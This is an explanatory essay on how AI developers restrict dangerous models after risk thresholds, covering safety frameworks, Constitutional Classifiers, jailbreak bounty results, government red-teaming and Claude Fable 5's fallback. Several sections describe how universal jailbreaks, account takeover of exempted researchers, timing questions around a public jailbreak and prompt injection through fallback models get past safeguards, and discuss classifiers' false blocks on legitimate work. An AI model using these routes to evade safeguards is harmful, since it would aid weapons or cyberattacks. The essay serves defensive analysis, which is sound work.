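# Which restrictions on a deployed AI model still hold once it passes a risk threshold

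## Risk thresholds and what makes a restriction enforceable

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do grave harm, especially by launching cyberattacks or making biological or chemical weapons. A company that finds such an ability can still release the model under deployment restrictions, which limit who may use it, for what, with which tools and how much. Whether a restriction holds depends on who is trying to get past it, how hard they try, and how long the company is willing to keep it in place.

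Restrictions usually take effect when a model reaches a risk threshold, a level of dangerous capability, set in advance by a developer or a government, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses nearly the same definition. The danger depends on uplift, which is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available sources and tools already give. A model's ability to explain virology or find software flaws is little evidence of danger by itself, because most of the knowledge involved is dual use, meaning it is useful for both legitimate and harmful ends.

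### Three sets of thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) sets four thresholds for its Claude models. Two concern weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred specialists who can guide the development of a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The other two cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks, so any limit Anthropic puts on hacking help comes from a separate decision.

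OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does cover them. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them with no human help. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model with High capability. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too, and must halt development until it has worked out what they should be. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the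 company was revising the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without extra safeguards could pose severe risks. On the same date, the company added a second category, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

Companies measure uplift against different baselines. For its High biology threshold, OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps the threshold from rising each time a rival releases a stronger model. But an attacker blocked by a restriction today can turn to whatever else is available now, so a model can be well above its threshold while the restriction on it denies an attacker rather little.

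### How a developer declares a crossing

All these thresholds are written descriptions rather than test scores, so someone has to judge when a model has met one. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a Risk Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive that decision but have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind (2025) starts with early-warning evaluations, expands them into a full analysis of the model's capabilities, and then explicitly decides whether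 the risk is acceptable.

In each case, the company that sells the model also decides whether it is dangerous. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes that framework for relying on "internal judgment with limited external accountability." The criticism also applies to the other two companies, though less to Anthropic, which has committed to outside review of some Risk Reports.

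Anthropic took a cautious approach with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, by applying stricter safeguards without having established that the model crossed a risk threshold. The threshold then in force concerned helping people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on proxy tasks for such work, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it released it under the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, partly to practise running them before they became necessary. The new classifiers (smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those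 they judge dangerous) at first covered only biological weapons.

Cybersecurity reached the same point on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High in that area. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why intent is hard to judge, using the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code. The code's owner might ask in order to fix them, and a thief might use the same words in order to break in. OpenAI therefore trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, monitored the rest automatically, and offered fuller access to people who proved who they were.

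OpenAI went through both stages of a declaration for a later model, Astra, in under four weeks. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and in *Path to Astra* it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. A company can also declare a threshold met before its models meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November filing in which Anthropic judged its threshold for automated AI research met "based on what we expect from future models." A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet that threshold.

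A company partly decides for itself what it must do once its model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Laws have begun to add some outside pressure. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices line up with new rules in California and the European Union. A developer can also always decline to release a model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models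 to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models.

### Where each restriction acts

Six kinds of restriction recur in practice. They differ in who enforces them and how early they take effect. The table lists them in order, from a customer's first contact to when the model acts.

| Restriction | What it limits | Who enforces it | When it acts |
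|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Who can reach the model at all, with a few chosen users first and more later | The provider, which picks the users | Before any request |
| Customer verification | What people can do until they have shown who they are, and sometimes where they work and why they need access | The provider, or a firm it hires | At sign-up or when a user asks for more |
| Rate cap | How much one account may use the model in a given time | The provider's servers | When a request arrives, before the model runs |
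| Subject limit | Whole fields, such as parts of biology or security work | The provider, through a classifier or trained refusals | When the system reads the request |
| Classifier | Single requests or answers that look dangerous | The provider's servers | On the request, and again while the model writes |
| Tool limit | What the model can act on, such as files, the web or a network | Whoever runs the software around the model | When the model tries to act |

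Tool limits differ somewhat from other restrictions because the provider doesn't control every tool. It can withhold its own web browser or its own machine for running code, but many business customers connect the model to their own tools. The model writes a command and the customer's software carries it out, so the provider controls only whether the model writes the command.

Providers usually stack several restrictions because each one misses things. In a 2024 plan still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, and repair of whatever got through. The classifier that reads answers updates its score as the text appears, so it can cut off an answer halfway. The slower monitors cannot stop an answer, but they have time to examine it with a more capable model. Anthropic also exempts some vetted organisations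 from particular classifier blocks, so that a laboratory with a good reason to ask about a pathogen can get a reply, and it monitors how they use the exemption.

Nearly everything in the table depends on the model being hosted, meaning that it runs on computers its provider controls and users reach it only through the provider's service. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run them on a private machine, where there is no sign-up page, classifier or cap, and the developer has no record of the use. Refusals that the developer trained into the model remain in the downloaded weights, but further training can remove them. If somebody finds a dangerous use in a hosted model, the provider can change the service the same day, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot take back or disable the copies people have already downloaded.

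Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, so securing the weights belongs with restrictions on use. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it described more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights of a large model take up a lot of storage, so this limit makes theft slower and more likely to be noticed.

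Keeping a model hosted limits access to a dangerous capability only as long as no one else openly releases a model with the same capability. In February 2026, OpenAI expected that many models with strong hacking ability, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described defenders' advantage at the time as brief and possibly temporary.

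### Enforceable against whom

A restriction is enforceable against a particular adversary to the degree that it makes that adversary fail, give up, or get caught in time. Adversaries vary widely in skill and resources. A curious novice has one account and little skill or patience, and will mostly try published tricks. A criminal group has money, stolen identities and members who do this for a living, and it will spend up to what the crime brings in. A state can employ specialists for years and try to steal the model's weights, and it may be able to build its own model.

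Developers draw similar lines. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect against sophisticated attackers outside government. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, did not require security against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. In the current policy, Anthropic recommends that the industry be able to withstand well-resourced teams once models can help create novel weapons, and top-tier states once models automate research. An ASL-3 safeguard that fails against a foreign intelligence service has therefore not failed at its stated purpose, although the harm may be just as bad.

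The most common way to get around a hosted model's safeguards is a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets the model to do what its safeguards should have stopped. Most jailbreaks work for only one or a few questions, but a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. Anthropic built its 2025 safeguards mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, because it reasoned that a weapons project takes a long time and many separate exchanges. It did not design them to block single facts that anyone can look up.

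A simple deterrence test puts the attacker's choice into one line. The attacker goes on while

p × V > C + q × L

where p is the chance of success, V the value of success to the attacker, C the cost of the bypass, q the chance of being caught and L the loss that follows. Suppose, with invented figures, that success is worth $200,000 and being caught costs $100,000. A criminal group has a 30 percent chance of getting through, spends $20,000 on it and runs a 10 percent risk of being caught. It weighs $60,000 against $30,000 and goes ahead. A novice has a 1 percent chance, loses $1,000 worth of time and runs a 20 percent risk. That is $2,000 against $21,000, and the novice stops.

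If someone posts a working universal jailbreak online, the novice's chance rises to the group's 30 percent. The cost of the bypass drops to almost nothing, because anyone can copy what one expert paid to find. The comparison becomes $60,000 against $20,000, so the same restriction no longer deters the novice, the person it used to deter most effectively.

Classifiers lower p and raise C. Identity checks and monitoring raise q, and they also make L matter to the attacker because they tie the account to a real name. V should count only what the attacker gains over the next best route. Anthropic found in its own testing that some jailbreaks make the model noticeably worse at its work, which usefully lowers V. But V also falls to nearly zero when an open-weight model offers the same help. Attackers then don't bother with the restriction, which looks to the provider like successful deterrence,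 even though they may carry out the attack using the open-weight model.

The test assumes that attackers have a rough idea of their odds, and many do not. It also fits attackers who seek profit better than it fits fanatics. Someone who wants mass death and does not expect to survive gives L little weight, and a state acting through intermediaries may not fear L much either. Against such attackers, a restriction has to work through p and C, by making the attempt fail, because the prospect of punishment will not stop them.

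Long projects help the defender. If a bypass gets any one request through 80 percent of the time and a project needs 20 requests, the chance that the classifier blocks none of them is 0.8^20, or a little over 1 percent. The attacker can reword a blocked request and try again, so the project may still succeed, but each block adds an entry to the provider's records. The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent, which is false for a universal jailbreak, since one that works on the first request will probably work on the rest.

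Some attackers will get through, so the second test is whether the provider finds and repairs the bypass before anyone can use it at scale. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to reinforce its classifiers against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks, depending on the threat. It looks for jailbreaks by paying outside researchers who report them, reviewing past traffic, and having specialist firms watch forums and black markets. To repair a bypass, it uses a language model to write many variations on the attack and retrains the classifier on them. This works well against attacks closely related to the original and less well against others. Anthropic has since automated part of the search. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists as completed in October 2026 the goal of an in-house method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all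 its paid outside researchers combined.

A repair time of days to weeks can be adequate for biological weapons but too slow for hacking. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs the model's help over a long stretch of laboratory work, so a repair in the second week may cut the project off near its start. According to OpenAI, a programming model can work alone for hours or days. One working attack on widely used software can reach many victims before anybody has read the logs. In either case, a repair cannot take back answers the model has already given.

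### False alarms and the price of keeping a restriction

Both tests so far concern attackers, but most people who encounter a restriction are not attackers. In a hypothetical example, 10 out of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would therefore flag about 10,000 harmless sessions and about 10 malicious ones.

- Malicious sessions caught: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
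- Harmless sessions flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 = 9,999.9, or about 10,000.

About one alarm in a thousand is real, even though most people would describe the classifier as 99 percent accurate. Malicious sessions are so rare that even a well-made classifier, with a small error rate on ordinary sessions, raises far more false alarms than real ones. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need more than 800 hours to review them all and would find ten malicious sessions.

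Catching a larger share of the malicious sessions barely improves this ratio, since there are only ten to catch. Reducing false positives, the harmless requests that the safeguard blocks, improves it much more. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in a hundred is real. A second check also helps. If the first classifier kept its 1 percent rate, and a slower, more capable model re-examined every alarm with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, about 100 false alarms would remain beside the ten real ones. Anthropic's 2024 plan for monitoring followed this design, with a cheap model scanning everything and a stronger one examining what seemed suspicious. In practice, two models will often misjudge the same ambiguous request, so the gain is smaller.

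An average false-alarm rate of 1 percent also doesn't show how unevenly the false alarms are distributed. A classifier for biological weapons rarely blocks a request for a recipe. Its false alarms are concentrated among people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden kind. If all 10,000 false alarms in the example fell within 20,000 sessions of serious biology, the classifier would block half of those sessions, and the users most affected would be vaccine researchers and others whose work protects people from biological weapons. OpenAI acknowledged the same problem in security when it wrote that restrictions had historically "created friction for good-faith work."

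Enforceability depends partly on how much of a burden a restriction creates, because providers loosen restrictions that are too burdensome. Blocked customers complain or move to a competitor with fewer blocks, and staff have to defend a measure whose benefit is an attack that did not happen. Restrictions can also use extra computing power. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra at about 20 percent. Anthropic reserved the right from the start to remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if Claude Opus 4 turned out not to need them, and it had already cut false positives considerably between the research version of its classifiers and the one it released. Such loosening can be good engineering or a retreat under commercial pressure, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which because the provider holds the figures on false positives and missed attacks.

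Exempting verified users spares the people who trigger most of the false alarms. It also makes protection depend more on the identity check and less on the classifier. An attacker who can pass for a vetted researcher, or who takes over a real one's account, faces weaker safeguards than a member of the public.

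## Classifiers against weapons questions: Claude and GPT models since 2025

The classifiers that Anthropic switched on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 came out of research it had published a few months earlier as Constitutional Classifiers. People, many of them seeking prize money, have since spent thousands of hours attacking successive versions. Reasonably good figures now exist for how much work a bypass takes and how many harmless requests the classifiers block.

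### From written rules to a blocked answer

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English for what a classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, allowed topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while blocked topics include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Both kinds of rule are necessary because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry tends to block too much ordinary chemistry.

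*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic turns this list into a working filter. A language model with no safety training writes many requests in the list's permitted and forbidden categories, then answers them. Software translates and rewords these examples and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise a subject even when the wording hides it. Another model generates new attacks, and the researchers add harmless text from outside contractors to reduce false positives. They then train a language model on the whole collection to distinguish permitted content from forbidden content. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real cases of misuse.

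The first generation used two classifiers. One checked the whole request before the model began to answer. The other checked the answer as the model produced it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, it estimated the probability that the finished answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off as soon as that estimate rose above a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous answers but also cuts off more harmless ones. Because the system cannot undo a stop, a single estimate that is wrongly above the threshold is enough to end a harmless answer. The researchers therefore gradually switched during training from scoring the current estimate to scoring the highest estimate so far.

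Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each check by replaying a sample of attacks from their first trial. About 16 percent succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14 percent against a model that Anthropic had trained to refuse, so the model's own refusals did very little against determined attackers. Adding the request check cut the success rate to 2 percent, and adding the answer check as well cut it to 0.5 percent.

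### The prototype and the usable version

For the first, two-month trial, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a firm that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. The 183 who took an active part tried to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000 a report. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

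The participants spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, so nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nine reports contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail instead of half, no report contained answers to more than five.

The prototype managed this partly by blocking about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. It also needed a lot of computing power.

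Sharma and colleagues then built a usable version by specifying many more permitted categories, resetting the thresholds and building the classifiers from a smaller model. This version covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers attacked it with machine-generated prompts. According to Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86 percent of these attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The rise was not statistically significant, although it was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Computing costs rose by 23.7 percent.

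Anthropic's two results come from different versions of its classifiers. The prototype withstood 3,000 hours of human attack but was too restrictive to release. The usable version added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals, but it had so far faced only automated attacks on a narrower subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader set of weapons, false positives came to about 1.74 percent of ordinary traffic.

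From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic also ran a public challenge to get past its classifiers against chemical weapons questions. The challenge had eight questions, and 339 people got past at least the first. Together they worked on it for roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, and they shared $55,000. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

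Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. An attacker outside the challenge would probably need longer, because an automatic grader told the entrants whether an answer was good enough, while someone building a weapon would have to find that out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have repaired them. But the challenge lasted only a week and the advertised prizes were $10,000 and $20,000, and a criminal group or a state could spend far more time and money looking for a way past the classifiers.

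### The 2026 redesign

Each first-generation classifier judged only one half of the conversation, so it could miss harmful exchanges that look harmless unless both halves are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new design that Anthropic developed in three steps.

The first step was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that prompted it. Testers looked for high-risk flaws, meaning attacks that got usable answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, so the rate fell by more than half. Four of the attacks on the old pair were universal and took an average of 27 hours each, while the only universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. However, the new classifier cost about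 50 percent more to run.

To reduce the cost of running the classifier, Anthropic put a smaller one in front of it. The smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the larger one for a decision. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check, which the user doesn't notice. Together with other engineering savings, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

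The third step replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which needs even less computation. As a model processes each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe on a large Gemma model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model used as a classifier needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

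In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of them to a separate classifier. For those, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier make partly different mistakes. On a set of recorded attacks, their scores overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and using both let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

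The whole system uses 3.5 percent of the computing that the old pair of classifiers used. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1 percent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The restriction is probably more likely to last as a result, because the company would save little by switching it off.

The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This is the lowest rate of any version, but it is based on one flaw. Testers found five high-risk flaws in 569,000 attempts on the earlier version, which had two separate classifiers. If the new system were just as easy to break, they would find about 1.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none almost half the time. The bounty programme also found no fully universal jailbreak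 of the earlier version, but experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues.

The redesign also reduced false positives by less than Anthropic's figure of 87 percent suggests. Anthropic ran the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05 percent of requests. Anthropic compares this with 0.38 percent in 2025, but that figure came from different classifiers, rules and traffic. In the side-by-side comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the old pair of classifiers refused 0.073 percent and the new system 0.050 percent, a fall of about a third. The two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one. The redesign's clearest gain is therefore that it needs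 less computation. A low refusal rate also depends on the classifiers covering a narrow subject, and Anthropic later widened them for Claude Fable 5.

| | Prototype | Usable version, early 2025 | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Attackers | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | Machine-generated attacks | Human testers, about 1,736 hours |
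| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success cut from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk flaw, no universal jailbreak |
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | High | 23.7% | Roughly 1% |

### Delay and detection

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the company's standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon, and explicitly says that safeguards need not be 100 percent effective. The other layers of safeguards are meant to detect bypasses and close them.

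Besides monitoring past traffic offline, Anthropic offers a standing bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. A skilled attacker who needs 50 hours to find one would earn $520 an hour by reporting it for the top bounty. Outside firms watch for jailbreaks on sale and for stolen access keys, especially those of organisations that Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers. Anthropic staff vet each exempted organisation by hand, checking that it is legitimate, complies with Anthropic's policies and has decent information security.

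Anthropic tested its repair method on about 16,000 recorded attack prompts. It retrained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, then tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but wrongful blocks on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though putting it into service could take days. Anthropic allowed weeks to months for attacks that expose a basic flaw in the design, and the weakness behind the exchange classifier looks like such a flaw.

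The argument for relying on delay depends on how long a weapons project takes. Anthropic expected a novice to need dozens of questions over weeks or months. It also expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. A novice who depends on published jailbreaks would therefore keep losing access partway through.

This argument is persuasive for that kind of attacker, but less so for others. The one-in-five figure was a forecast, not a measurement. An organised attacker could also ask all their questions on a single day when a jailbreak is available and do the laboratory work afterwards. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure about this, and that its protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little help. A skilled attacker who finds a private jailbreak doesn't have to wait for a public one, though Anthropic thought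 such a person was unlikely to stay ahead of everyone else searching for jailbreaks, including people seeking bounties.

Anthropic also measured how much help a model still gives under a jailbreak. The company gave 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model plus a working jailbreak written by an expert. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet search group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and it tested only one jailbreak. Later measurements suggest that jailbreaks vary a lot in how much they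 reduce a model's performance. On a test of graduate-level science, Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 scored 74 percent normally, 32 percent under one jailbreak and 49 percent under another.

### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and often works with the companies that make them, reported less reassuring results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. The institute's experts may be better at finding jailbreaks than the people Anthropic recruited. The institute cautioned that getting a model to comply does not show that a novice could use the answer.

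The same testers also found that jailbreaking was getting harder. In two tests of biological safeguards on leading systems, six months apart, the expert time needed for a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The ratio is correct, but it compares only two systems, and the testers broke the first so quickly because a publicly known weakness still worked on it. They had to develop a new attack for the second, and they expected that a novice would take far longer.

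Progress was also very uneven. Some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Even on well-defended systems, the UK AI Security Institute often found it much easier to get forbidden answers outside biology. Open-weight models remained especially hard to protect. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, and the institute concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it. A company could therefore do considerably better without a scientific advance.

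Like Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute defends safeguards as a way to delay misuse. Strong defences on the most capable models give governments and companies time to prepare between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can easily use it. But the hours an expert needs to bypass those defences may soon be a poor measure of that time. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, the next bypass may take far less of an expert's time.

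### Hacking safeguards on GPT models

OpenAI also screens conversations in stages. Cunningham and colleagues note that for biology, a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns the subject, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines those that do. Hacking is harder to police this way because so much legitimate programming looks similar.

The UK institute tested the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.5 in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model takes many steps. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That is little time for a criminal group that expects to make money from an attack. OpenAI then updated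 its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

OpenAI has since strengthened these safeguards. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. For Astra, the first model it rated Critical for hacking, it focused on training the model to refuse. OpenAI reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

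These percentages measure something different from the institute's hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company runs its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the model in normal service, so the complete system should be harder to break. The comparison with Sol also favors Astra, because OpenAI used attacks designed to beat its earlier models. To check whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks, the company took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training.

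A refusal rate for single requests can also make a model look safer than it is when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI also ran a stricter test in which automated attackers adapt to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

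As of late November 2026, the UK institute's blog listed no post devoted to the jailbreak resistance of a GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude 5.2 model. The institute's results can appear elsewhere, though. For example, OpenAI's documentation included its findings on how easily Astra's reasoning can be monitored.

OpenAI has a team on duty around the clock to respond to new jailbreaks of Astra, and it is working with other companies on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and some work with no obvious connection to security.

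## Blocking whole subjects: Claude Fable 5 and its successors

Anthropic had made a similar choice three months earlier and applied it to whole subjects. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with classifiers that blocked much of cybersecurity, most chemistry and almost all biology. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had targeted only a narrow set of weapons questions. The new ones also blocked a lot of harmless work, and Anthropic knew they would when it switched them on.

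### One model, two products

Anthropic offered the same model under a second name, Claude Mythos 5, with some of the blocks lifted. At launch, it gave a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers Mythos 5 without the hacking blocks. It planned to give selected biologists a version that lifted the biology and chemistry blocks but kept the hacking blocks, so that each group would get only the abilities it needed. The two products have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around the model, which Anthropic can change without retraining it.

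When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, a less capable model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls fallback. At launch the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users see a notice that the model has changed and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. If users turn fallback off, a blocked request pauses the conversation and they can reword the request. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up fallback themselves. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

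A mistaken fallback hurts users less than a mistaken refusal because they still get an answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that Fable would complete 60 of 100 harmless tasks and Opus would complete 50. If a classifier wrongly blocks all 100, users lose 60 completed tasks when the requests are refused, but 10 when they fall back to Opus. This makes it easier for a company to block broadly.

An attacker whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 gets only the help that model already offered. The difference in capability between models can be large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the versions released in September, describes a test in which models without safeguards tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded fully in 245 of 250 trials and Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, in 131.

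Fallback can also create a weakness. AI agents read web pages and files in which an attacker may have hidden instructions, which is known as prompt injection. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), cites results from the September system card. In one test of coding agents, 64 percent of requests to Fable 5.1 fell back to another model. Every successful attack came through one of those requests, and none succeeded against the 2,826 answers that came from Fable 5.1 itself.

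The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fallback models, because the classifiers had already diverted the most suspicious requests from Fable to them. But in its wider tests of behaviour, Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with fallback did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that the stronger model would have refused.

### Four classes of hacking request

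After Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic published the rules its hacking classifiers were supposed to follow. The rules sort requests into four classes.

| Class | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a company's network, with its permission, to test its defences | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
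| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow, though some false positives will occur |

Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals routinely do high-risk work. Whether that work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission. A classifier can't reliably determine either from the text, since anyone can claim to have the owner's consent.

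Anthropic made an even finer distinction in its rules for finding software flaws. It wanted to allow searches for flaws that other widely available models could find, and to block searches for flaws that only Fable could find. A classifier would often have to decide which kind of search it was before the search had found anything. The correct decision would also change each time another company released a better model.

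It is much easier to tell from the text whether a request concerns hacking at all. An attacker has to make the request look as if it belongs to another subject to get past a subject limit, while a plausible excuse may be enough to get past a finer limit within the subject. Broad limits are therefore easier to enforce, but they also block professionals who work in the subject.

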